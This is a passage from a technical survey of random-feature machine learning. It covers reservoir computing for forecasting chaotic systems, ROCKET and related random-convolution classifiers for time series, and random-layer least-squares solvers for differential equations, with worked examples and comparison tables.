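The two conditions in Jaeger's proposition leave a wide gap. For a large dense matrix with independent random entries, the largest singular value is about twice the spectral radius, so the proposition guarantees echo states only up to a radius of about 0.5 and rules them out only above 1. In all of Jaeger's experiments, networks with a radius below 1 had echo states, even when it was only slightly below. Rescaling A to a radius below 1 has been the standard recipe since, but within the gap it rests on his experience rather than a proof.

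A spectral radius above 1 can also work if the inputs are strong. Jaeger's example is a single unit with recurrent weight 2. With zero input, it settles near 0.96 or −0.96, depending on where it starts. If the input always lies between 3 and 4, the total inside the tanh is at least 1, where the slope is at most 0.42. Each step then multiplies the difference between two states by at most 0.84, so the difference shrinks toward zero.

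The spectral radius also controls how long the memory lasts. While signals are small, the trace of an old input shrinks by roughly the radius at every step. After 50 steps, about 0.001% of it remains with a radius of 0.8, and about 60% with a radius of 0.99.

### Forecasting in closed loop

To forecast a system, the readout learns to predict the next input from the current state. After training, the network takes each prediction as its next input in place of a measurement, so it runs on its own as a simulator of the system.

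In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. The Lyapunov time is the average time in which they grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. An error of one part in a thousand therefore reaches the size of the signal after about 7 Lyapunov times, and doubling that time requires an initial error of one part in a million.

Jaeger and Haas (2004), in *Harnessing nonlinearity*, tested the method on the Mackey–Glass equation, a standard source of irregular series:

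dx/dt = 0.2 x(t − 17)/(1 + x(t − 17)¹⁰) − 0.1 x(t)

Their reservoir had 1,000 units, 1% of the possible connections and a spectral radius of 0.8. They trained it on 3,000 steps and discarded the first 1,000. After 84 steps in closed loop, the error was about 0.006% of the series' standard deviation, lower than the best earlier result by a factor of 700. A refined version raised that factor to 2,400. Deviations from the true series became visible after about 1,300 steps.

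The Lyapunov time of this series is about 170 steps, so the standard 84-step test covers only half a Lyapunov time, while 1,300 steps covers nearly 8. At that growth rate, an error of 0.006% at step 84 becomes about 8% at step 1,300, so the two results are consistent. But the data came from a noise-free simulation. A forecast that starts from a measurement with a 1% error would stop tracking the series after about five Lyapunov times, even with a perfect model. Earlier recurrent networks typically had only 5 to 30 units.

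Their second test was to recover symbols sent over a simulated radio channel with echoes, distortion and noise. They compared a reservoir of 46 units, with 47 trained weights, to three standard methods that also had 47 adjustable parameters each. When the noise was low, the reservoir's error rate was about 100 times lower.

### A chaotic system with hundreds of variables

Pathak, Hunt and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Free Prediction of Large Spatiotemporally Chaotic Systems from Data*, forecast the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes, among other things, an unstable flame front. The state to be predicted is a wavy curve on a ring. One reservoir of 5,000 units was enough for a ring of length 22, sampled at 64 points, but a ring of length 200, sampled at 512 points, would have needed a much larger reservoir.

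Sixty-four reservoirs of 5,000 units each covered the longer ring. Each reservoir predicted 8 adjacent points, taking as input those 8 and 6 more on either side. During the forecast, neighbouring reservoirs exchanged their predictions. The error stayed low for about 8 Lyapunov times. Solving the true equation from the reservoirs' first output gave a forecast that stayed accurate only slightly longer, so the reservoirs had learned the dynamics well, and the small error in that first output was the main limit on the forecast.

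Splitting the ring also made the readout feasible to compute. A single reservoir with all 320,000 units would need a matrix HᵀH of about 800 GB, compared with 0.2 GB for each small one. Forecasts were about equally good on rings up to eight times longer when the number of reservoirs grew in proportion.

Two details of the design depended on knowledge of the equation. First, the readout received the squares of the states as well as the states themselves. Without the squares, flipping the sign of every state would flip the sign of the output, so the negative of any valid forecast would also be valid. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation has no such symmetry, and forecasts made without the squares usually failed. Second, the reservoirs shared weights, as in a convolutional layer. When the same equation applied everywhere on the ring, one trained reservoir copied 64 times did as well as 64 separately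 trained ones. The copies failed when the equation included even a weak term that varied along the ring.

### Where trained recurrent networks win

Vlachas and colleagues compared reservoirs with trained recurrent networks on the same equation and on Lorenz-96, a simplified model of the atmosphere with 40 variables around a circle of latitude. They measured how many Lyapunov times pass before the error exceeds half a standard deviation:

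| Task | Reservoir | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz-96, all 40 variables | 2.31 | 0.97 | 1.34 |
| Lorenz-96, 35 combined variables | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Lorenz-96 with stronger forcing, all 40 | 2.35 | 1.73 | 1.59 |
| Lorenz-96 with stronger forcing, 35 combined | 0.60 | 1.17 | 1.22 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, 64 networks in parallel | 4.8 | 4 | 3.5 |

The Lorenz-96 figures are the best over all the settings tried, chosen on the test data, so they overstate how well every method performs. For the first row, the average over all settings was 0.79 for reservoirs and 0.55 for GRUs.

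Reservoirs forecast better than the LSTM and GRU networks when given the full state of the system, but worse when given only 35 combinations of its variables. Those 35 carry about 98% of the system's energy, but a network has to infer the rest of the state from past values. With this reduced input, the reservoirs' forecasts also often diverged, while the LSTM and GRU forecasts remained stable and reproduced the system's long-term statistics. Vlachas and colleagues suspect that the largest reservoir that fit in memory was still too small.

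Trained recurrent networks also need fewer units than reservoirs. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, LSTMs with 80 units matched reservoirs with 1,000, but the reservoirs trained much faster.

Later evidence is similarly mixed. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026), a tutorial review, cites studies in which reservoirs match or beat LSTMs and transformers on various forecasting tasks, but warns that reservoir accuracy can depend heavily on settings that are hard to choose. *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems* (2023) compared methods on many low-dimensional systems and found that, with enough training data, large general-purpose models beat physics-based ones at both short and long horizons.

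The newest rivals to echo state networks are pretrained models. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (2026) describes Panda, which was trained on a large collection of synthetic chaotic systems, and Chronos, which was trained on time series in general. In *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026), the newer Chronos-2 was less accurate than Panda over short horizons. Like other general time-series models, it also failed in long forecasts to reproduce the shape of the attractor, the set of states a system keeps returning to. In tests by Vlachas and colleagues, reservoirs matched long-term statistics well when given the system's full state.

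### Polynomials in place of the random network

*Next Generation Reservoir Computing* (Gauthier, Bollt and colleagues, 2021) removes the random network. The features are a constant, the current input, a few past inputs, and all products of these up to some degree. The readout is still trained by ridge regression.

For the Lorenz equations of 1963, a chaotic system with three variables, they used the current and previous values as input. These 6 numbers, their 21 distinct pairwise products (including squares) and a constant make 28 features. Training on 400 points took less than 10 milliseconds, and the model forecast about 5 Lyapunov times ahead. They report that this is comparable to optimized reservoirs with hundreds to thousands of units. They estimate that their method takes 33 to 162 times less computation than an efficient 100-unit reservoir. It also needs only two warm-up points, whereas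 an ordinary reservoir needs thousands.

The connection to reservoirs is exact if the units are linear. Without the tanh, the state is a weighted sum of past inputs:

r(t+1) = B u(t) + A B u(t − 1) + A² B u(t − 2) + …

Squares and products of such states are then combinations of products of past inputs, so a linear reservoir with a polynomial readout uses the same polynomial features as the direct method, mixed together by A and B. The random matrices produce many different mixtures of recent inputs without anyone having to choose them, but they add no information of their own.

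Choosing features by hand works well when they suit the system. The only nonlinear terms in the Lorenz equations are products of two variables, so quadratic features suit them unusually well. Gauthier and colleagues also tested an electronic circuit whose equations contain a hyperbolic sine, and they forecast it about as well using 62 features up to the third degree.

Zhang and Cornelius (2022), in *Catch-22s of Reservoir Computing*, studied a harder problem, predicting which of several attractors a system will end up in. The polynomial method did this accurately from very little data when its features included the exact nonlinear terms of the system's equations, but it did no better than chance when those terms contained a tiny error. Echo state networks worked without these terms, but they needed data covering almost the whole approach to the attractor before they could identify it.

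The polynomial method also has trouble with large systems because the number of features grows quickly. For the 512-point ring with two time steps, there are 1,024 linear features, about 525,000 products of two and about 180 million products of three. A patch of 20 points, as in the split design of Pathak and colleagues, needs only 861 features up to the second degree. The size of a random layer doesn't have to grow this way. *Adaptive Nonlinear Vector Autoregression* (2025) replaces the fixed polynomials with a small trained network for noisy chaotic data, so the model can no longer be fitted in one step.

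### Reservoirs in physical hardware

A physical random layer used as an extreme learning machine only has to respond to its current input, but a physical reservoir must also retain information about earlier inputs. Many materials do this naturally because a disturbance takes time to die away. In 2003 Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka used ripples in a bucket of water to distinguish the spoken words "zero" and "one". In 2014 Kristof Vandoorne and co-authors built a 16-node reservoir from light paths on a silicon chip. It performed simple logic tasks requiring memory, at speeds of up to 12.5 billion bits per second, and the reservoir itself consumed no power.

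Recent work studies how to design such devices and their readouts. *Photonic reservoir computing with complex networks* (2026) compares a small-world network, in which most links are local and a few reach far, with a random network that has matching eigenvalues. This separates the effect of the wiring pattern from that of the eigenvalues. *Adaptive Sensing of Continuous Physical Systems for Machine Learning* (2026) trains a small neural network to compute new readout weights from the device's state at every step, so the readout can adapt while the physics stays fixed.

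Speed claims for reservoir hardware often leave out the computation in the reservoir itself. *Reservoir Computing as a Language Model* (Köster and Uchida, 2025) reports that reservoir models train and run far faster than transformers, but it counts only the trained layers and assumes that optical hardware will run the reservoir almost instantly. In the paper's largest plain model, the readout takes about 153,000 multiplications per character. If the model's 2,600 units are fully connected, updating the reservoir state takes 6.8 million, or 44 times as many, so the reservoir would account for most of the computation on an ordinary computer.

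### Language and selective memory

Köster and Uchida trained three kinds of model to predict the next character in 9 million characters of Shakespeare. Each had about 155,000 trained weights and received 32 characters at a time:

| Model | Test loss | Equivalent number of equally likely characters |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.67 | 5.3 |
| Reservoir of 160 units with an adaptive readout | 1.73 | 5.6 |
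| Reservoir of 2,600 units with a linear readout | 2.01 | 7.5 |

The last column is e raised to the loss, which would be 59 for uniform guessing among all 59 characters. The adaptive readout uses a small trained network to compute its weights from the reservoir state, as in the physical version. It closed most of the gap with far fewer random units, so the improvement came more from training than from the reservoir. The 32-character window also keeps transformers from using distant text, which is their main advantage.

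Bendi-Ouis, de Coudenhove and Hinaut (2026), in *CogScale*, tested memory more directly with 14 artificial tasks, most of them at two levels of difficulty. One task is to repeat every symbol after a fixed delay. On the harder version, an echo state network's error fell from 0.63 with 1,000 trained weights to zero with 10,000. Another task is to copy a whole sequence after waiting for a signal. The best echo state network made no errors on the easy version but had an error of 0.70 on the harder one. LSTMs had errors of 0.57 and 0.84 on the two versions, while transformers stayed at or near zero. When the task was to add up marked numbers, the best echo state network's error rose from 0 on the easy version to 0.69 on the harder one.

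Bendi-Ouis and colleagues searched thousands of reservoir settings for each task. Because this took so much computation, they tested echo state networks only up to 10,000 trained weights, but the other models up to 100,000. Larger reservoirs might have handled the harder versions of the tasks.

Even so, the pattern follows from how a reservoir stores its inputs. Jaeger and Haas showed that, under certain conditions, a reservoir of N units can remember about the last N inputs. This memory suits tasks with a fixed delay, because the answer is always the same number of steps back. In selective copying, another CogScale task on which echo state networks did poorly, only a few marked symbols matter. Because A and B are fixed, the reservoir can't learn which ones, so irrelevant symbols take up space and the important ones fade just as fast. Raising the spectral radius slows the fading for both.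 An LSTM can learn a gate that opens only for marked symbols, and a transformer keeps the earlier inputs and learns which ones to attend to.

Smooth physical systems rarely need such selection. If all the variables of the Lorenz system are known, their current values determine the future, so the network can safely forget earlier ones. If only one variable is known, then by a theorem of Floris Takens, more than 2D successive values of it are generally enough to reconstruct a system whose attractor has dimension D. The Lorenz attractor has a dimension of about 2.06, so five values suffice, and even a network with a short memory can hold them. For Lorenz-96 with 40 variables, the dimension is about 27. If part of the state is missing, the readout must then fit a complicated function of dozens of numbers, which takes many more random features.

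Several designs combine random dynamics with trained selection. Bendi-Ouis (2025), in *Echo State Transformer*, runs several reservoirs in parallel and applies attention, the transformer's trained lookup, to their states instead of to every past input, so the computation per step stays constant however long the sequence is. Shiratsuchi, Tanaka and Tamukoh (2025), in *Reservoir Computing inspired Matrix Multiplication-free Language Model*, put random matrices inside a recurrent language model and share them across all its layers. In one version, the weights that compute the gates are also random, but training still sets a minimum for how much each layer remembers. The models had up to 19% fewer parameters, trained in 9.9% less time and generated text in 8.0% less time, while performing comparably to the original. The time savings were modest because backpropagation still trained the rest of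 the network.

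## Random convolutions for classifying time series

Time series classification assigns one label to a whole series of measurements, for example whether the electrical trace of a heartbeat is normal. A forecasting network has to store information about earlier inputs as new ones arrive, but a classifier receives the complete series at once, so it can slide filters along it as an image network does over a photograph.

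### The UCR archive

Researchers test most methods for this task on a public collection that the University of California, Riverside, started in 2002 with 16 datasets. By 2018 it had 128, including electrocardiograms, the brightness of stars over time and leaf outlines converted into series. Each dataset comes with fixed training and test sets so that anyone can reproduce a result.

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) uses a joke method to show why researchers should test on all the archive's datasets. The method discards the first quarter of every series and gives the rest the label of its nearest training example. It beat the same classifier on the full series on all 20 hand-picked datasets. Across the 85 datasets then in the archive, it won clearly on 19 and lost or drew on 66. Researchers therefore usually rank the methods on every dataset and compare average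 ranks, although these don't show how large the differences are.

### ROCKET

Dempster, Petitjean and Webb (2019), in *ROCKET*, describe a random layer followed by a linear readout. They call the filters "convolutional kernels", but these are short lists of weights, unrelated to the similarity functions of kernel machines. The method has four steps:

1. Rescale each series to mean zero and standard deviation one.
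2. Draw 10,000 random filters. Each has 7, 9 or 11 Gaussian weights, shifted so that they add up to zero, and a bias between −1 and 1. Each also has a random dilation d, which means that its weights multiply every d-th value of the series. A coin flip decides whether to pad the ends of the series with zeros so that the filter can be centred on the first and last points.
3. Slide each filter along the series and keep two features: the largest total and the proportion of positive totals, known as ppv.
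4. Fit a ridge regression readout to the 20,000 features.

The dilation is 2ˣ rounded down, with x drawn uniformly between zero and the value at which the filter spans the whole series. For a series of 500 points and a filter of length 9, dilations run from 1 to 62, and about half the filters have a dilation of 7 or less. Most filters therefore respond to local detail, and a minority respond to slow changes.

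For example, a filter with weights −1, 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5, centred on the peak of a bump 1, 4, 1, gives −1 + 8 − 1 − 0.5 = 5.5. This example uses no padding and skips the rescaling.

| Series | Dilation | Totals | Maximum | ppv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 4, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | −1.5, −2.5, 5.5, −2.5, −1.5, −0.5 | 5.5 | 1/6 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | −0.5, −1.5, −2.5, 5.5, −2.5, −1.5 | 5.5 | 1/6 |
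| 0, 1, 4, 1, 0, 1, 4, 1 | 1 | −2.5, 5.5, −2.5, −2.5, −2.5, 5.5 | 5.5 | 2/6 |
| 0, 0, 1, 4, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.5, 7.5, 0.5, −4.5 | 7.5 | 3/4 |

Moving a bump in the time series changes neither the maximum of the convolution output nor its proportion of positive values (ppv). Adding a second identical bump leaves the maximum unchanged but doubles the ppv. The ppv is the step activation of the 1958 perceptron averaged over all positions, so the nonlinearity of this random feature model is in how it summarizes the convolution output.

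ROCKET had the best average rank on 85 UCR datasets, slightly ahead of InceptionTime, an ensemble of five trained convolutional networks, and of HIVE-COTE and TS-CHIEF, two large ensembles that combine many kinds of classifier. None of these differences was statistically significant. But ROCKET trained and tested on all 85 datasets in 1 hour 50 minutes on one processor core, while InceptionTime took more than six days on graphics cards and TS-CHIEF more than 11 days.

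### Which random choices matter

Dempster and colleagues changed one part of the design at a time:

| Default | Alternative | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum and ppv | Maximum only | Much lower, the largest effect of all |
| | ppv only | Slightly lower, not significant |
| Dilation on an exponential scale | No dilation | Clearly lower |
| | Uniform dilation | Significantly lower |
| Weights that add up to zero | Uncentred weights | Clearly lower |
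| Gaussian weights | Weights of −1, 0 or 1 | Slightly lower, not significant |
| Length 7, 9 or 11 | Always 7, always 9 or always 11 | No significant difference |
| Random padding | Always or never padding | No significant difference |
| 10,000 filters | 5,000 filters | Slightly but significantly lower |

These tests reused the 40 datasets that guided the choice of design, which favours the default. Even so, the large effects come from design decisions about how to summarize the output and which time scales to cover. The particular weights matter little, since redrawing all 10,000 filters typically changes the accuracy on a dataset by about 0.4 percentage points.

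### Removing the randomness

*MINIROCKET* (Dempster, Schmidt and Webb, 2020) replaces ROCKET's random filters with a fixed set. Each filter has nine weights, six equal to −1 and three equal to 2. MINIROCKET uses all 84 possible arrangements of these weights with a fixed set of dilations, and computes only the proportion of positive values (ppv) from each filter's output. It was more accurate than ROCKET on 61 of 109 datasets and less accurate on 45, mostly by small margins.

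MiniRocket still sets its biases from data. It convolves each filter with one randomly chosen training series and uses quantiles of the output as biases, so they suit the output's scale. With biases drawn between −1 and 1, as in ROCKET, it was significantly less accurate. A variant that computes the quantiles from the whole training set is deterministic and equally accurate. So the layer needs many different filters and sensible biases, and random drawing is only a convenient way to get the filters.

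Fixed weights also reduce computation, because the 84 filters can share two thirds of their arithmetic. MiniRocket took 8 minutes on the 109 datasets, compared with 2 hours 2 minutes for ROCKET.

*MultiRocket* (2021) also applies the same filters to the differences between neighbouring values, and it adds three summaries of the filter outputs. One is the average position of the positive outputs, which restores some of the location information that ROCKET discards.

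*HYDRA* (Dempster, Schmidt and Webb, 2022) went back to random weights but changed the features. It divides the filters into groups of eight and, at each position in the series, picks the filters with the largest and smallest outputs in each group. The features are counts of how often each filter is picked over the whole series.

### The 2023 comparison

Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall (2023), in *Bake off redux*, ran the main methods on 112 UCR datasets, with 30 different training and test splits for each. These are average accuracies:

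| Method | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HIVE-COTE 2 | large ensemble | 89.1% |
| MultiRocket with Hydra | mostly fixed filters | 88.4% |
| H-InceptionTime | trained networks | 87.6% |
| MiniRocket | fixed filters | 87.4% |
| Hydra | random filters | 87.0% |
| ROCKET | random filters | 86.8% |
| ResNet | trained network | 83.3% |
| Nearest neighbour with time warping | no training | 75.6% |
| Plain convolutional network | trained network | 72.7% |

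The original ROCKET is thus slightly behind the best trained networks, and its successors are level with them or slightly ahead. Middlehurst and Bagnall, who helped develop HIVE-COTE 2, warn that its designers had evaluated years of changes on these same datasets. On 30 further datasets, HIVE-COTE 2's lead over MultiRocket with Hydra was no longer significant. Training on all 142 datasets took about 264 hours for HIVE-COTE 2 and 1.3 hours for MultiRocket with Hydra.

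The differences between methods in the ROCKET family can disappear on series with several channels, such as the axes of a motion sensor. *Improving Multivariate Time Series Classification with Class-Wise Training and Model Aggregation* (2026) reports no significant difference among ROCKET, MiniRocket, MultiRocket and Hydra on 25 such datasets.

### Why it works

The training sets are small, with a median of 217 examples across 142 standard datasets (Dempster, Foumani and colleagues, 2025, *MONSTER*). An Inception network has to fit about 500,000 weights to those examples. ROCKET doesn't train its filters, so they can't overfit, and the ridge penalty limits overfitting in the readout, even though it has far more features than examples. The archive also mixes very different kinds of data, which Middlehurst and colleagues think leaves neural networks without a common structure to exploit.

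Discarding position helps when a pattern can occur anywhere in the series. *RocketPFN* (O'Rourke, Trisovic and Bertsimas, 2026) illustrates this with the ShapeletSim dataset, which has 20 training series of 500 points. The series in both classes are random noise, but those in one class also contain a short triangular pulse at a random position. A strong general-purpose classifier did no better than chance on the raw values but was almost perfect on features from 1,000 random filters. A short random filter rarely matches the pulse exactly, but enough of the filters respond slightly more to the pulse than to noise, and the readout adds up these small differences.

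Dempster and colleagues tuned ROCKET's settings on 40 randomly selected datasets, which is a form of training even though gradient descent never updates the filters. On the 45 datasets they held back, TS-CHIEF ranked ahead of ROCKET, though not significantly, so the tuning seems to have helped only a little.

### Larger datasets

The MONSTER collection contains 29 datasets with between 10,299 and 59 million series. On one of its satellite datasets, Dempster and colleagues compared a single layer of random filters with a trained two-layer network. The random filters made fewer errors when training data was scarce, and the trained network made fewer when it was plentiful. These are averages over all 29 datasets, with total training times:

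| Method | Type | Error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quant | fixed features, trained decision trees | 18.8% | 20 hours (CPU) |
| ConvTran | trained network | 19.5% | 5 days 6 hours |
| H-InceptionTime | trained networks | 19.7% | 6 days 6 hours |
| Hydra | random filters | 22.7% | 48 minutes |
| TempCNN | trained network | 25.3% | 2 days 9 hours |
| FCN | trained network | 28.8% | 2 days 12 hours |

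H-InceptionTime beat Hydra on 24 of the 29 datasets, and ConvTran beat Hydra on 23. The simpler trained networks did worse on average, mainly because of long audio recordings, where their filters may cover too short a stretch of sound. Quant had the lowest average error. Its features are quantiles over fixed intervals of the series and, like Hydra's, are not learned, so part of Hydra's deficit may come from its linear readout or its choice of features.

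There is no single training set size at which trained networks overtake fixed random filters. In the 2023 comparison, H-InceptionTime's average rank among eight methods improved from 5.2 on datasets with fewer than 100 training examples to 3.9 on those with 700 or more, but MultiRocket with Hydra also improved and still ranked first on the larger datasets, with an average rank of 2.7. MONSTER's results are for Hydra alone, which is 1.4 points less accurate than that combination on the UCR datasets, so a stronger set of fixed filters might stay ahead up to larger training sets. HIVE-COTE 2 is impractical at MONSTER's scale because it takes too long to train, as *The Meta-Learning Gap* (2025) points out.

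### Pretrained models and other rivals

If a network can learn general features from huge collections of unlabelled series, those features should help most when labels are scarce. In *Big Models, Small Gains*, Jain, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested this on six MONSTER datasets with two pretrained forecasting models, Reverso and Chronos-Bolt. They froze each model, trained a ridge readout on its internal features, and compared it with MiniRocket, MultiRocket, Hydra and Quant, using 1%, 10% or all of the training labels.

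The best frozen model was reliably worse than the best of the four in 15 of 17 settings and tied in the other two. On smartphone motion recordings, it trailed by 16.9 points with 1% of the labels and by 1.9 points with all of them, whereas the idea predicts the opposite pattern. The pretrained models came closest to winning on earthquake recordings, where Chronos-Bolt beat all the random-filter methods but scored about a point below Quant.

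Jain and colleagues also tested both models with random weights. The pretrained versions did better on five of the six datasets, by up to 23 points. Learned weights therefore did better than random ones in the same network, but a random or fixed layer designed for classification did better than either. Random filters also made the results less stable. With 1% of the labels on a set of brain recordings, changing only MiniRocket's random seed moved its accuracy between 59.1% and 65.5%.

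O'Rourke and colleagues kept ROCKET's 10,000 random filters and replaced the ridge readout with TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. TabPFN takes the labelled examples as input and predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. This raised the average accuracy on 92 UCR datasets from 88.2% to 90.0%, the same as HIVE-COTE 2, with a median run time of about 30 seconds on a graphics card. The method, which they call training-free, involves no training on the target data, but TabPFN itself was pretrained. With TabPFN as the classifier, 200 features from 100 random filters reached 87.4% on 103 datasets, while the features of three pretrained time-series models reached 84.5% to 85.9%.

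These averages don't show the large differences between datasets. *TimEE* (2026) reports scores where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Phoneme, a speech dataset, MiniRocket scores 0.72 and the pretrained Chronos-2 scores 0.84. On measurements of airway pressure in pigs, MiniRocket scores 0.997 and Chronos-2 scores 0.845.

*FERRETS* (Guillaume, 2026), the newest competing method, also feeds an untrained layer into a ridge readout. It cuts windows of random length and dilation from a series and turns each into eight bits. In one version, each bit records whether an eighth of the window lies above the window's average. The features are the counts of each eight-bit pattern. Of the ten other methods timed on the UCR datasets, only MultiRocket with Hydra was significantly more accurate, and it took about 25 times as long. On the MONSTER datasets that both could complete, FERRETS was significantly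 more accurate than MiniRocket, which took 3.7 times as long to fit.

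## Solving differential equations with random layers

A differential equation relates an unknown function to its rates of change. For example, u″ = f describes a taut string. Here u is the string's height at position x, f is the load on the string, and u″ measures how sharply the string curves. Boundary conditions fix the height at the two ends, and solving the equation means finding u from f. Engineers usually do this with the finite element method, which divides the region into many small pieces and represents the solution by a simple polynomial on each piece.

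A neural network can represent the whole solution as u(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ s(wⱼx + bⱼ). The programmer picks sample points and looks for weights that satisfy the equation at those points and the boundary conditions at the ends. The right-hand sides of the equations serve as training targets, so nobody has to know the solution in advance.

Maziar Raissi, Paris Perdikaris and George Karniadakis introduced physics-informed neural networks in their current form in 2019. Training one adjusts all its weights by gradient descent to reduce the total squared mismatch. With a random layer, only the readout weights aⱼ are unknown. If the differential equation is linear, each condition is a linear equation in the aⱼ, and a single least-squares calculation finds them.

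The activation function has to be smooth. A ReLU's second derivative is zero except at its kink, so a network of ReLU units can't represent a nonzero u″. Random-layer solvers mostly use tanh, sine or Gaussian units.

### A worked example

Take u″ = 2 between 0 and 1, with u = 0 at both ends. The exact solution is u = x² − x, which dips to −0.25 in the middle. Suppose a random draw gives three units: sin(x + 1), sin(2x + 0.5) and sin(3x − 1). The second derivative of sin(wx + b) is −w² sin(wx + b). Imposing the equation at x = 0.25 and x = 0.75, and the boundary conditions at 0 and 1, gives four rows:

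| Condition | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u″(0.25) | −0.95 | −3.37 | 2.23 | 2 |
| u″(0.75) | −0.98 | −3.64 | −8.54 | 2 |
| u(0) | 0.84 | 0.48 | −0.84 | 0 |
| u(1) | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0 |

The first row is the equation −0.95a₁ − 3.37a₂ + 2.23a₃ = 2. With four equations and three unknowns, no readout satisfies all of them. The least-squares solution is about (0.43, −0.71, 0.02). It satisfies the two u″ rows to within about 0.002 but misses the boundary values by about 0.013. Its value at the midpoint is −0.263.

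Multiplying the boundary rows by 100 reduces the boundary errors to less than 0.0001, but u″ is then 2.08 and 1.92 at the two sample points. With so few units, the weighting only reduces the error in some conditions by increasing it in others, while adding units reduces all the errors together.

### Comparisons with trained networks and finite elements

In *Local Extreme Learning Machines and Domain Decomposition*, Dong and Li (2020) divide the region into subdomains and give each its own random layer. Extra rows in the least-squares problem make neighbouring solutions agree in value and slope where they meet. Each row involves only one or two layers, so most of the matrix is zero and the solver runs faster. On a diffusion equation, using two subdomains instead of one cut the time from 277 to 79 seconds with the same total number of units.

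The test problem for the method was u″ − 10u = f between 0 and 8, with f chosen so that the exact solution was a known wave. Adam and L-BFGS are two standard gradient-based optimizers.

| Method | Largest error | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-informed network, Adam | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 508 s |
| Physics-informed network, L-BFGS | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,036 s |
| Four random layers of 75 units | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.67 s |
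| Four random layers of 125 units | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 s |
| Finite elements, 50,000 pieces | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.62 s |
| Finite elements, 100,000 pieces | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.24 s |

Finite elements were slightly better at 0.6 seconds, but random layers were about 100 times more accurate at 1.3 seconds. However, the finite element code used straight-line pieces, whose error normally falls only fourfold when their number doubles. Higher-degree pieces converge much faster on a smooth solution like this one, so the comparison favours the random layers.

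The advantage of random layers over networks trained by gradient descent varied with the problem. On a diffusion equation, the random layers reached an error of 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ in 28 seconds, while the deep Galerkin method, which trains its network, reached 5.8 × 10⁻³ in 3,201 seconds. On an equation for a travelling wave, the error was 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ for the random layers and 2.6 × 10⁻³ for the deep Galerkin method.

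Chen, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Traditional and Machine Learning-based Algorithms for Solving PDEs*, call their version the random feature method. They solved the same wave problem with one hidden layer of tanh units, either random or trained with Adam:

| Units | Largest error, trained | Largest error, random |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.026 | 0.025 |
| 400 | 0.0068 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 800 | 0.014 | 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
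| 1,600 | 0.0089 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Each random unit covered only one patch of the interval, whereas each trained unit covered all of it. This difference probably explains little of the gap, because Dong and Li got similar accuracy with one random layer over the whole interval and with several smaller ones.

Chen and colleagues also scale every row by its largest entry, so that no condition dominates the fit. They tested this on a loaded beam with a stiffness of 30 million, which multiplies the rows for forces but not those for displacements. With 800 unknowns and 4,000 rows, their error in the horizontal displacement was 6 × 10⁻¹¹, compared with 6 × 10⁻⁴ for the method of Dong and Li, which does not scale the rows. Without scaling, adding sample points could make the result worse, with the error rising from 0.00016 with 1,200 rows to 0.0018 with 14,400.

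Their comparison with finite elements is less reassuring. On a plate with two holes and no known exact solution, both methods converged as resolution increased, but to displacements that differed by 3 to 4 percent. Either one method was converging to a wrong answer or the two programs were solving slightly different problems. Chen and colleagues give no run times.

Random layers are easier to justify when the shape is awkward. A square with 40 holes, some nearly touching, is hard to divide into finite elements, and leaving out the cluster of close holes changed one of the stresses by up to about 50%. A random layer needs only sample points, and the program can delete any that fall inside holes. In a test on this shape with a known solution, 12,800 random features gave relative errors of around 10⁻⁷.

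### Why the linear solve is more accurate

Taking the second derivative of sin(wx + b) multiplies it by −w², which multiplies its contribution to the squared error by w⁴. If one unit has weight 1 and another has weight 10, the error surface curves about 10,000 times more sharply along the second unit's readout weight. The learning rate has to be small enough for the steep direction, so the shallow direction takes on the order of 10,000 times as many steps. The total error drops quickly at first and then almost stops falling.

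Gradient descent would have this problem even if the hidden layer were frozen and only the readout were trained. A direct solver avoids it by factorizing the matrix, which handles the steep and shallow directions in one computation. This is possible because freezing the hidden layer keeps the problem linear. Chen and colleagues found that, for problems in few dimensions, the gain from training the hidden weights did not make up for the harder optimization.

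Rounding errors then limit accuracy. The condition number of a matrix, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value, measures how strongly rounding can disturb the solution. The matrices here often have very large condition numbers because many random units are nearly linear combinations of the others. The usual ridge formula makes this worse, since forming HᵀH squares the condition number. For example, 10¹⁰ becomes 10²⁰, which is too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. Dong and Li therefore pass H itself to a standard least-squares routine, but their errors still stop falling once the layer is wide enough. Chen and colleagues suggest rescaling or reformulating the system and leave a careful analysis to later work.

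Convergence proofs came after the experiments. *Solving Partial Differential Equations with Random Feature Models* (2025) bounds the error of an exact kernel method, then the error of approximating the kernel with random features. *A Convergence Analysis of the Random Feature Method for Linear PDEs* (2026) covers linear equations.

### Where random layers struggle

The range of the random weights affects accuracy more than almost any other choice. In one test by Chen and colleagues, the fastest wave in the solution had a frequency of 4 after rescaling. With 400 sine units, the error was 0.06 for weights between −1 and 1, 5 × 10⁻⁸ for weights up to 3, and below 10⁻¹² for weights up to 4. Tanh units were more accurate with smaller weights, with errors of about 10⁻¹⁰ for weights up to 1 or 2 and 0.02 for weights up to 8.

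Chen and colleagues also report that random weights are usually more reliable than evenly spaced ones. For sine units, this is partly because the evenly spaced grid happened to be a poor one. Each patch had 100 units, combining each of ten weights with each of ten biases. Sine units that share a frequency span only two independent functions, and opposite weights share a frequency, so the whole grid provides only 11 independent functions.

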